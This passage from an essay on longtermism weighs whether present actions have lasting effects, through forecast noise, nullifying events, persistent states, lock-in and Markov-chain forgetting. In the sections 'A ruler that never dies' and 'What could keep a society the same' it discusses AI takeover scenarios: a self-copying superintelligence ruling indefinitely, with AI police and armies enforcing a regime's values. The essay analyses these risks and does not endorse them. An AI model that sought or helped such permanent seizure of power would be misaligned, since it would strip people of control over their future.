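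In response to the worry about complex reasons, Thorstad accepts that it may be wrong to assume complete symmetry, but points out that good and bad effects can largely cancel without it. He is right, but what remains may still matter when the stakes are very large. If an action has a 51 percent chance of saving a million lives and a 49 percent chance of causing a million deaths, most of the expected benefit cancels, but the action still saves 20,000 lives in expectation.

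A planner who is clueless about long-run effects can't use them to choose, so they don't count towards what her goal foreseeably depends on, just as they wouldn't if they cancelled. But cluelessness leaves her worse off than cancellation would, because she can't be confident that the option with better near-term effects is better overall. If the long-run effects cancelled, she could set them aside and act on the near-term ones.

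### Forecasts that get noisier

Webb models the idea that prediction gets harder with time. He imagines someone who wants to do good and doesn't care when the good happens. For each future year t, she has an estimate of an action's benefit, which is the true benefit plus random noise whose variance grows with t. Before she sees any estimate, she expects the benefit in each year to be zero on average.

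She should therefore shrink each year's estimate by the same formula as before, with a noise variance f(t) that now depends on the year:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the benefits she thought possible at the start. D(t) works like a discount rate. She cares about distant benefits as much as near ones, but she gives them less weight because her estimates of them are less reliable.

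Suppose the noise variance grows in proportion to time and equals σ² after fifty years. If she estimates that an action will save ten lives a year for ever, she should count five lives in year 50, about 0.9 in year 500 and about 0.1 in year 5,000. The first thousand years add up to about 152 years of the full benefit, and the first million years to about 495. The total keeps growing, but extremely slowly.

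If the noise variance instead grows with the square of time, and still equals σ² at year fifty, the total value over all future time is only about 79 years of the full benefit. Webb shows that, in general, the total is finite when the variance grows faster than in proportion to time, and has no upper limit when it grows in proportion to time or more slowly.

Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* used randomised trials in development economics to predict effects from one to twenty years ahead, then compared the predictions with what happened. The noise in the predictions increased fairly gradually and roughly in proportion to time, which is the borderline case in Webb's model. But the data couldn't easily distinguish a straight line from a slight curve, and in this model a slight curve determines whether the total is limited or unlimited. Twenty years of trials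 also provide very little evidence about year 5,000.

Growing noise reduces only the dependence a planner can foresee, since a benefit might be real and permanent even when the planner's estimate of it is useless. Webb's model also doesn't fit cases where the uncertainty comes early and then ends, such as a choice that might tip the world into a condition it will stay in for a very long time.

### Events that wipe out a difference

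In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models attempts to put the world into a good state that it would not otherwise have reached, in the hope that the difference will last. Such an attempt may stop mattering because of a later event, which Tarsney calls an *exogenous nullifying event*. There are two kinds. Suppose you help humanity survive a danger that would otherwise have wiped it out. A later catastrophe may destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place.

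Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant average rate, r per year. The probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), so a benefit in year t counts for that fraction of its full value. At r = 0.001, or one event per thousand years on average, the difference you made has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, 37 percent of lasting a thousand years, and less than 1 percent of lasting five thousand.

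To find out what a steady yearly benefit is worth in total, you add up these fractions over all future years:

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r

At r = 0.001, a benefit that could in principle last forever is worth as much as 1,000 years of that benefit at full strength. About 63 percent of this value comes in the first 1,000 years and 99 percent within about 4,600. Whether the Earth stays habitable for a million years or five hundred million therefore makes almost no difference to the total.

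The yearly rate r at which later events wipe out a difference depends on what the difference is. Listed companies have a half-life of about ten years, so their r is about 0.07. If closure is the only event that can wipe out a steady yearly benefit to such a company, the expected total benefit is about fourteen times the yearly amount. Tarsney expects r to be higher for improvements to institutions or social values than for the survival of humanity, because people can undo those improvements or might have made them later anyway.

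He then compares spending a million dollars on public health in poor countries with spending it on preventing human extinction. He assumes the first would buy 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or years of life in good health. The second would do its good in the far future, which he takes to begin a thousand years from now. He deliberately chooses cautious numbers. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

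In the *steady-state* version of the model, people stay on Earth and civilisation produces six billion good years of life every year, about as much as today. Multiplying this by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 years of life per year. To match the health programme's 10,000 years of life, the difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average. So preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

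In the *cubic-growth* version, people start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of space they occupy grows with the cube of time, and at first so does the number of stars. Each star supports an average of 300 million people. The benefit of having survived therefore grows every year, but the chance that it still depends on your million dollars shrinks.

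Exponential decay eventually outweighs cubic growth, but this takes a long time if r, the yearly rate of nullifying events, is small. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer makes the total ten thousand times larger, at least while people are still spreading through the Milky Way. The break-even rate in this version is about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The table shows the ratio of the good the money does when spent on preventing extinction to the good it does when spent on public health.

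| Nullifying events per year (r) | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows which row applies. Tarsney thinks r is below 0.01, but can't rule out values so small they would hardly matter over a hundred trillion years. The other inputs are nearly as uncertain. If a million dollars reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and far-future civilisation is a hundred times as valuable as today's, the break-even rate in the steady-state version rises from 0.000000012 to about 0.006.

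Calculating with a middling value of r would also be a mistake. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.00001. A steady yearly benefit is then worth either 100 or 100,000 years of itself, which averages about 50,000. Averaging the two rates first gives about 0.005, which would make the benefit seem worth only 200 years. Low values of r dominate the average because the benefit lasts so much longer when the rate is low.

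For the same reason, a very small chance of the bottom row can decide the comparison. Tarsney thinks we should give at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to settling the stars and, if that happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate of 0.000001 or less. One millionth of 47 million is 47, so preventing extinction still looks much better even if every other possibility is worth nothing. But the argument then relies on a one-in-a-million scenario and on a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry about this, since many people suspect that expected value is a bad guide when everything depends on tiny probabilities of enormous results.

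Tarsney also considers two reasons why it might be hard to improve the far future. Either nothing we could do would make a large and lasting difference, or some of our options would and we can't tell which. He thinks the second is much more plausible. His reason is that someone with ordinary abilities who knew the exact chances of every result of every action could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a better path, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. If he is right, the far future depends on many things that ordinary people could do now, but they can foresee very little of the effects.

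Unlike growing noise, a nullifying event can remove something from a causal footprint. If a war in year 600 destroys a civilisation that you saved, whether there is a civilisation in year 700 depends on the war and its causes, but no longer on your having saved it. At r = 0.001, whether civilisation exists in year 100,000 depends very little on what anyone does today, but it may depend on many events in the few thousand years before that date.

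## The case that a few lasting states decide the long run

A shop can reverse a price rise the next week, but an extinct species stays extinct. In terms of Tarsney's model, far fewer later events could wipe out the effect of the extinction than that of the price rise. If the world could enter one of a few states that hardly anything would end, the long run would depend on which one it entered, even though most everyday effects might still fade or cancel out.

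### A recipe for effects that last

Greaves and MacAskill start from the set S of every state the world could be in at a single moment, described in complete detail. A group of these states, A, is a *persistent state* if the world, once in A, would probably stay in A for an extremely long time. The world can still move between the states within A. For example, "humanity exists" covers an enormous number of detailed states, with different people alive and different weather.

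They then describe a situation in which someone's choice would not wash out. There are two or more persistent states, and one is much better than another. The world isn't in any of them yet, but it might settle into one in the foreseeable future, and somebody can do something now that changes the odds.

Suppose one persistent state is worth 10 units a year and another is worth 6. The world is sure to enter one of them soon, and either would last a million years on average. An action that raises the probability of the better state by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 × (10 − 6) = 0.004 units a year in expectation. The yearly gain is tiny, but it doesn't shrink while the states last, so it adds up to 4,000 units.

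A state can persist without being an attractor. A marble on a level, slightly rough table stays wherever you put it, although nothing draws it there. The recipe requires only that the world would stay in the state once it got there, not that many different histories lead to it.

It can be hard to say exactly what has to persist. Suppose someone hopes that a particular country will dominate the world for a million years because it values freedom. The country could keep its name and power but lose its freedom within a century. If we define the state narrowly, by a particular set of laws, the world will probably leave it soon, while a state defined broadly, by who is in charge, may last much longer but include both wonderful and terrible futures. The argument works only if the feature that lasts also makes the future better or worse.

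### Extinction

Greaves and MacAskill's clearest example is human extinction. They think the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny, so the absence of humanity is a persistent state. They also count humanity's existence as a persistent state, because they expect it to last a very long time if nothing goes wrong soon.

This doesn't quite fit their own recipe, since the world is already in one of the two states, the one where humanity exists. It fits better if the two states are extinction and a humanity so secure that hardly anything could destroy it, because people haven't reached that security yet. An asteroid search could then have a permanent effect by helping people survive until they live around several stars, even if asteroids stop being a threat to the species after that.

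How much this matters depends on the odds and on how many people might live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill compare various projects with malaria nets, which they estimate save 0.025 lives per $100. Finding the remaining near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres wide would cost at most another $1.2 billion. The chance that one hits the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would reduce this risk by a twentieth.

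Each $100 then lowers the risk of extinction by roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives, that is worth about 300,000 lives. On their low estimate of 10¹⁸ it is worth 0.3 lives, still more than the same money would save through nets, but on their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ it is worth only 0.00003. So even a permanent loss doesn't always dominate a decision, because the chance of preventing it can be too small.

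Human extinction may also not end civilisation on Earth for good. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen. Even if no other species did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

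If both chances are one half, the probability that nobody replaces us is a quarter. If the replacements would be about as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth roughly 75 percent less than if nobody could replace us. Preventing extinction mostly changes who lives here, and its value depends on whether the replacements would do better or worse than humanity. MacAskill adds, however, that whatever killed off humanity might well make the Earth less habitable for other species too.

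Schwitzgebel uses the same possibility to question whether extinction would be bad in the long run. Suppose a year with humans and other thriving species is worth X, a year with the other species alone is worth X/100, and a year on a planet ruined by human self-destruction is worth X/200. If humanity is bound to destroy itself in 10,000 years, the next billion years are worth about 5 million X. If people instead stopped having children now and died out peacefully, those billion years would be worth about 10 million X.

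Schwitzgebel isn't recommending this. He thinks the story is about as plausible as the usual one, and that we have no good way to choose between them. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity is doomed. With his other numbers unchanged, staying is the better choice if humanity has just over a 0.5 percent chance of thriving for the whole billion years. He replies that this calculation leaves out the chance that a happier, more peaceful species would evolve if humans left early.

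### A ruler that never dies

A persistent state can also include a large and thriving population. Greaves and MacAskill's main examples involve *artificial superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Suppose an authoritarian country develops it well before anyone else. The country's leader might use the advantage to dominate the world, with an AI police force to stop rebellions and an AI army that would never stage a coup. Before dying, the leader could hand power to an AI with the same goals.

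An AI that took power could copy itself as easily as people copy software today, so it would not age. Greaves and MacAskill think it could rule for as long as civilisation lasted. That might be true whether its goals were cruel or kind, so the value of the future would depend largely on which AI took power.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe in the coming century is at least 0.1 percent, and that a billion dollars of carefully chosen work would prevent it in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, even on their most restricted estimate of future lives. This spending looks far better than paying for asteroid searches, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Astronomers can count asteroids, while Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures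 and rely on expert judgement.

### What could keep a society the same

History seems to count against permanent regimes, because empires fall and children abandon their parents' beliefs. MacAskill replies that a ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, and yet always ends up in a slot. His fullest argument is in an essay from the series, which also appeared separately as Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

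He looks for effects that meet three conditions. They must be *path-dependent*, meaning they could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. They must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good we should expect that future to be.

Rulers have so far found it hard to have such effects because they die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't make institutions follow their wishes after their deaths. MacAskill thinks *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove all these limits.

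A dominant government that wanted to keep a constitution forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal, then give the AGI authority over AI soldiers and police. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI from accidents. If the AGIs doing the daily work changed as they learned, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's machines.

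People might also stop dying of old age, or run as software that anyone can copy. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even if rulers did die, they could design successors who shared their values. A dictatorship wouldn't need to spy on its citizens if they had all been built to love it. People who could edit their own minds might make a belief permanent, for example by choosing to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey him.

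An immortal ruler could still lose power to a new weapon, a drought or a foreign army. But inventions would stop upsetting the established order at *technological maturity*, the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could. Even before then, better forecasting and technology would help rulers avoid mistakes and cope with natural disasters. A single group that controlled the world would also face no foreign armies.

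Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defending territory stayed much easier than attacking it, a situation known as *defence-dominance*. In the past this has always been temporary, as when castles favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks defence-dominance could last between star systems, where an attacker must cross enormous distances in plain view. Whoever claimed a star first could then keep it, so it would matter permanently whether people allocated stars by auction, by some agreed principle, or to whoever got there first.

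These mechanisms depend on one another. A copied dictator isn't safe from foreign rivals, and technological maturity doesn't stop a ruler from changing his mind. Someone who doubts that any one mechanism is enough may still think several together would be.

A reader commenting on MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, offers a simpler argument. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in societies' values and institutions. After a period of very rapid growth, those changes will slow greatly, and so will changes in values and institutions. This argument doesn't depend on immortal dictators, but it gives no reason to think that change would ever stop, and even very slow change can take a society a long way in a million years.

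### Lock-in

Writers often call such outcomes *lock-in*. The word suggests a state that nobody can leave, but a ruler who could change the laws at any time and never does would have much the same effect. MacAskill therefore prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

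Suppose ten political systems each have a one-in-ten chance of eventually governing the world, and a war then leaves only two with any real chance. On this definition the war is a lock-in event, even though neither system governs the world yet and the winner may take centuries to emerge. A society can also be locked into a repeating pattern, such as an endless series of booms and busts.

The definition of lock-in needs to be about how events unfold, not what someone knows. If you open a letter and learn that your rich aunt left everything to charity, you become much less uncertain about your future, but opening the letter didn't lock anything in.

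There is also no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because nobody has said how large the reduction in uncertainty must be to count as lock-in. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

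To see what a third means, suppose the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The variance is 100² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the outcome, and the odds otherwise stay even, the expected variance falls by a third. It also falls by a third if events this century are certain to shift the odds from even to about 79 to 21, in either direction, without settling the outcome. MacAskill's figure is therefore compatible with either a real chance of total lock-in or no lock-in. It is also a personal judgement that depends largely on how soon AGI arrives and how quickly technology advances afterwards.

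### A billion years of small risks

Schwitzgebel argues that even very small risks end nearly everything if they continue for long enough. For the sake of argument, he grants a 1 percent chance that surviving the next 10,000 years would almost eliminate the risk of extinction and lock in good values. He then supposes that every million years after that, there is a 1 percent chance that humanity dies out or something else undoes the achievement.

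A billion years contains a thousand of these periods, so the chance of lasting that long is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004 percent. Counting the 1 percent he started with, it is roughly one in 2.3 million.

The chance that a particular person's action makes the difference is smaller still. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that your vote decides an election with ten million voters at about one in ten million. He thinks it should be far less likely that something you do today leads to a trillion extra happy lives more than a billion years from now. Before that many descendants could exist, at least 999 billion other people would have lived closer to the event than you, each with their own plans.

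His arithmetic is right, but it still allows states to persist for a very long time. At a risk of 1 percent per million years, a state has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten million years and lasts about 100 million years on average, which is certainly "extremely long". Schwitzgebel's thesis is only about effects a billion or more years away. He thinks we should ignore the effects of our actions after some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but he doesn't say when.

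### When the risk keeps falling

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. The *hazard* is the chance that a state ends during a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose it is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each period after that. The chance of surviving them all is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

The chance of survival is about 82 percent after five periods and levels off near 81 percent, however many more follow. If the hazard had stayed at 10 percent, the chance would have been 35 percent after ten periods and about 0.003 percent after a hundred.

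MacAskill gives the general rule in a note. If h(t) is the hazard at time t, the chance that the state lasts until then is

S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral adds up all the hazard so far. The state has some chance of lasting forever if the total over all future time is finite; otherwise it is certain to end eventually. The hazard therefore has to fall fast enough to keep the total finite, which roughly means faster than 1/t.

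He also suggests how a political regime's hazard might fall. If the leaders of a world government can very probably keep power for ten years, they could use that time to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that control can also grow in scope. A group might at first only make sure that it stays in power, and later begin to fix particular laws or values.

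The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to control the far future. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have had a decisive effect on it. Some of their values have survived, in modified form, for over 250 years. Those values could last much longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds them into AI-enforced institutions.

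But "very probably" can lead to very different results, depending on the risk in each stage. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, so that ten stages take about 10,000 years and 27 take more than a billion. The table compares a 10 percent risk in every stage with a risk that starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, and with Schwitzgebel's constant risk per million years.

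| Risk that the state ends | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a billion years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every million years | 99.99% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 10% in every stage, with stages doubling in length | 35% | 6% | 0 |
| 10% in the first stage, halving with each stage | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If leaders run a 10 percent risk in every stage, their risk per year falls because the stages get longer. But it falls only about as fast as 1/t, so the regime is certain to end eventually. Even so, the regime is over a thousand times as likely to last a billion years as a state with Schwitzgebel's constant risk. For the regime to have a real chance of lasting forever, its leaders would have to keep lowering the risk per stage toward zero.

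### Reasons the hazard might fall, and reasons it might not

In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier version of Schwitzgebel's case, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell described two ways the risk of extinction could fall. People could spread out among the stars, so that no single disaster would reach everyone, or a friendly and extremely powerful AI could watch over everyone and stop them from doing grave harm.

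Spreading out can quickly reduce the risk of extinction. If each settlement has a 10 percent chance of destruction in a given period, and the disasters are independent, the chance that ten settlements all perish is one in ten billion. If the survivors keep founding new settlements, the risk keeps falling. But some disasters might not be independent. A hostile AI that could travel between stars, or a war that every settlement joined, might destroy them all.

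The two routes also protect different things. Distant settlements help some descendants of humanity survive, but make it harder for them all to keep the same values. Commenters on MacAskill's summary on the forum LessWrong raised this objection. One wrote that without faster-than-light communication, star systems could not stay in close enough contact to keep them from changing in different directions.

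Universal control might keep values the same, but it exposes everyone to the controller's mistakes. Schwitzgebel suspects that a system rigid enough to preserve today's values for a billion years would handle unforeseen problems badly, which could make extinction more likely. He also doubts that we could bind creative, intelligent descendants to our values forever. MacAskill would presumably reply that the rulers could design descendants who didn't want to rebel.

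Another LessWrong reader objected that designing new minds and editing old ones would speed up change, much as faster evolution would. Some people would freeze their values, the reader argued, but they would lose to people who could still adapt. This objection is good if the two groups compete, but much weaker if one group already controls everything or if a group that stops adapting can still defend its own star. So the disagreement about self-modification is partly about whether competition will continue.

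Holden Karnofsky argued earlier, in *Weak point in most important century: lock-in*, that enough scientific progress could make disruption extremely rare. People running as software would need few resources and might not exhaust them for billions of years. Most governments today try to improve their citizens' lives instead of keeping everything the same, but he expects the rate of improvement to slow eventually, and societies would then have less to lose by keeping things as they are.

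Technology can raise the hazard too. Someone who learns to design better vaccines may also learn to design more harmful viruses. Richer societies can afford more protection, but their members can also afford more dangerous equipment. We can't infer from the trend since 1945 which effect will be stronger in a million years.

Some dangers may also come from outside. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that ruled the Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet expanding aliens in about a billion years. He also doubts that any one power would get that far. If he is right about the aliens, the hazard can't keep falling towards zero for ever, although a state could last hundreds of millions of years before they arrived.

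The possibility that the hazard will keep falling can matter even if it is unlikely. If we give only a 1 percent chance to the pattern in which survival levels off at 81 percent, that alone gives a 0.8 percent chance of lasting a billion years, almost two hundred times the 0.004 percent from a constant risk. In his discussion with Chappell, Schwitzgebel agreed that it might be reasonable to give humanity's long-term survival a chance of about 1 percent, and that the stakes could remain enormous after dividing them by a hundred. He added that he was still wavering and might withdraw the concession.

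Schwitzgebel relied more on the claim that we can't tell which actions would help. A nuclear war, for example, might frighten the survivors into being more careful. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone but, if people survive, reduces the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent per century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years then rises from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. Schwitzgebel doesn't want a war, but he thinks we lack good ways to assess stories like this.

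Chappell finds the story far-fetched. He argues that a war might permanently damage civilisation, and that people who failed to prepare for the next pandemic after living through one seem unlikely to learn much from a disaster centuries in their past. More generally, he thinks we should expect knowledge, wealth and good institutions to make the future better unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel answers that greater capabilities made the twenty-first century more dangerous than the seventeenth. Chappell accepts that particular technologies create new risks, but doesn't think this makes progress in general as likely to harm the future as to help it.

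This disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted that some states last practically for ever. MacAskill's third condition requires a predictable effect on the value of the future, but making fewer futures possible doesn't by itself make the future better or worse on average. If people stop ageing, cruel rulers might keep power indefinitely, but people might also have enough time to learn from their worst mistakes. To use the recipe, a planner has to know which persistent state is better and what would make it more likely, as well as how long it would last.

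### Before and after the world settles

If persistent states exist, the amount of the world that a goal depends on changes when the world enters one. Suppose a goal for the year one million has a 90 percent chance of success if the world enters state A and a 10 percent chance if it enters state B. While the two states are equally likely, the goal has a 50 percent chance. An event that raises the probability of A to 60 percent raises the goal's chance to 58 percent.

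Once the world is in A, a similar event can't change which state the world entered. If the event also doesn't end A or affect the goal in some other way, it isn't part of the causal footprint. In the extreme case, if the goal is for humans to be alive in the year one million and humanity dies out next year, practically nothing that happens afterwards affects whether the goal is met.

This argument applies only to goals about whatever the lasting state keeps the same. A permanent world government might settle whether national armies ever exist again, but not which people meet and have children.

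A state can also have a low hazard even though many things could end it. Extinct species stay extinct without anyone guarding them. But suppose a regime faces a thousand potential rebellions, any of which would overthrow it, and lasts only because its police stop them all. It might be just as permanent as extinction, but its survival would depend on the police doing their job throughout its territory for as long as it ruled.

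## What a system forgets and what it remembers

What happens this week can matter to a goal for the year one million only if some trace of it lasts that long. Mathematicians and physicists have worked out when such traces last in simple systems. They say that a system *forgets* its start if knowing how it began eventually stops helping you predict what it is doing. The start can still affect what the system does after that point, even though knowing it no longer helps you predict.

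### Friction

Suppose you set a pendulum swinging gently, and you know its position and speed only roughly. The states it might be in form a small patch in its state space. Without friction, the patch circles through that space, but its area never changes. Different starting states never merge, so you could always work back from the exact present state to the original one.

With friction, the area shrinks as e^(−γt), where γ measures the strength of the friction. If γ is 0.1 per second, the area halves about every seven seconds, and after a minute it is about 0.25% of its original size. All the possible states converge on a single point, where the pendulum hangs still.

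Physicists call a system *dissipative* if these areas (or volumes, if the state takes more than two numbers to describe) shrink, and *conservative* if they stay the same. A conservative system can't have an attractor that draws in a region of starting states larger than itself, because that region would have to shrink.

The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the exact present state of the universe and all its forces, and could therefore calculate the whole past. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that this also requires different pasts to lead to different presents, which deterministic laws don't guarantee. Even a pendulum with friction meets this condition, because its motion always keeps a minute trace of how it started. But air molecules hit the pendulum at random, and their effect soon swamps such a small trace.

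Friction removes the effect of your push from the pendulum partly by passing it on to the air, where it changes how the molecules move. A goal about the pendulum eventually stops depending on how you pushed it, but a goal about the exact positions of the air molecules may still depend on the push.

### Chaos on an attractor

A dissipative system can also be chaotic. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Macroscopic Chaos Emerging from the Chemical Master Equation* (Matsumoto and Sasa, 2026) studies a model of three chemicals that interact through seven reactions. Its three Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which two nearby states can differ, are 0.065, 0 and −0.86. They add up to −0.795, so a small volume of starting states shrinks by more than half in each unit of time. But in one direction differences grow, doubling about every 10.7 units. The volume becomes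 thinner and longer, and has to fold back on itself to stay within the attractor.

If you change the starting concentrations very slightly, the concentrations at a much later moment will be quite different. But the change won't affect the share of time the chemicals spend at each concentration over a long period. Similarly, Lorenz thought a butterfly might change the order of the weather without changing the climate.

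Matsumoto and Sasa measured how fast this happens using *mutual information*, the average amount you learn about one thing by observing another, which is zero if the two are independent. Reactions in the model happen at random, so the later you measure the system, the less you learn about its starting state. Matsumoto and Sasa showed that in very large systems, the mutual information falls at a rate equal to the sum of the positive exponents. In this model the sum is 0.065 per unit of time, so you lose one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) every 10.7 units. This is also the time small differences take to double, because you lose one binary digit of the starting state with each doubling.

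The system keeps steadily losing information about its start until the random fluctuations are as large as the attractor, by which time hardly any is left. Their formula implies that this takes very roughly 70 units of time for a system of size 10,000, and 106 for one of size a million. Making the system a hundred times larger therefore preserves information about its start for only about 35 units longer.

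### Three random processes

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. They make it easy to calculate how much the starting state still matters.

Suppose a shop's trade is either busy or quiet. Each month, a busy shop turns quiet with probability 0.1 and a quiet one turns busy with probability 0.2. After one month, a shop that started busy has a 0.9 chance of being busy, and a shop that started quiet has a 0.2 chance. The effect of the start is the gap between them, 0.7. Every further month multiplies the gap by

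1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

so after t months it is 0.7^t. That is 0.028 after 10 months and 0.0008 after 20. Whichever way the shop began, its chance of being busy approaches two thirds.

The *mixing time* of a process is how long it takes, from any starting state, for its probabilities to come within a chosen margin of their long-run values. With a margin of one percentage point, the shop's mixing time is 12 months.

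The second process is a walk along the numbers 0 to 4. You start at some number i and repeatedly toss a fair coin to decide whether to move one step up or down. When you reach 0 or 4, you stop for good. Your chance of finishing at 4 from any number in between is the average of the chances from its two neighbours. The chance is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, so it rises in equal steps and equals i/4.

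The starting point therefore has a permanent effect. Someone who begins at 3 is three times as likely to finish at 4 as someone who begins at 1. But your chances at any moment depend only on your current position, so once you are at 3, it doesn't matter how you got there. A walk from the middle takes four steps on average, and coin tosses after it ends can't change the result.

The same thing can happen in evolution. Sober and Steel describe a population of fixed size in which, at each moment, one individual copies itself and one dies. Every individual has either trait A or trait B. If chance alone decides who reproduces and who dies, the probability that A eventually takes over equals its starting share. Selection can make the starting share matter more or less. The table applies their formulas to a population of four.

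| What decides who reproduces | Chance that A takes over if one of four has it | Chance if three of four have it | Effect of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| A is twice as fit as B | 53% | 93% | 40 points |
| The commoner trait is fitter | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75 points |
| The rarer trait is fitter | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points |

The starting state influences the outcome more than it would by chance alone when common traits have an advantage, and less when rare traits do. All four effects are permanent only if a trait can't come back after it has disappeared. If mutation can bring it back, the population never gets stuck, and eventually you can't infer anything about its distant past from its present state.

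"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. The third process also has two states, but the system leaves each with a probability of only 0.001 per step. The effect of the starting state is 0.998^t, which is 0.82 after 100 steps, 0.14 after 1,000 and less than 0.0001 after 5,000. Someone with a horizon of 100 steps would reasonably treat both states as permanent. Over 5,000 steps, both are temporary, and the starting state has almost no effect on where the system ends up.

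Sober and Steel make a similar complaint about theorems about infinite time. Life on Earth is only about 3.8 billion years old, so biologists need to know how fast information disappears, and knowing that it would all disappear eventually is little help.

*Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) proposes measuring how well a set of states holds a system in cases like this by adding up the chances that the system is still there at each future step. If the system has a 0.001 chance of leaving a state at each step, the total is about 1,000 steps, compared with about ten months for the busy shop. Bramson adds that a system may take so long to reach its attractor that its behaviour on the way matters more than the attractor itself.

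### What forgetting requires

According to the theorem that Sober and Steel use, a finite-state Markov chain loses all information about its starting state, exponentially fast, if it meets four conditions. Each condition rules out a different way for the chain to retain that information.

The system must be able to get from any state to any other, directly or through other states. The walk from 0 to 4 fails this condition because a walker who reaches 0 or 4 stays there. Extinction would also fail it if there were no chance of a replacement.

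The system must also have no fixed rhythm. If it switches between two states at every step, you can tell exactly where it is from where it started and how many steps it has taken. A small chance of staying put is enough to break the rhythm.

The probabilities have to stay constant. Suppose the shop's chances of changing state halve every month, because it signs longer and longer contracts. The effect of the start is then

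0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × …

which levels off at about 0.51. About half the effect lasts for ever, even though in every month the shop could still change. This is the same arithmetic that lets a political regime survive indefinitely if its yearly risk falls quickly enough.

Finally, the present state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Describing a shop only as "busy" or "quiet" is incomplete if the shopkeeper keeps more cash because she remembers a bad winter. Adding her memory to the description fixes this, but the enlarged system may take much longer to forget.

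### Forgotten on average or forgotten in fact

The number 0.7^t is a difference between two probabilities. You can't infer from it whether the shop's actual history would have been different, because that depends on how the later chance events come about.

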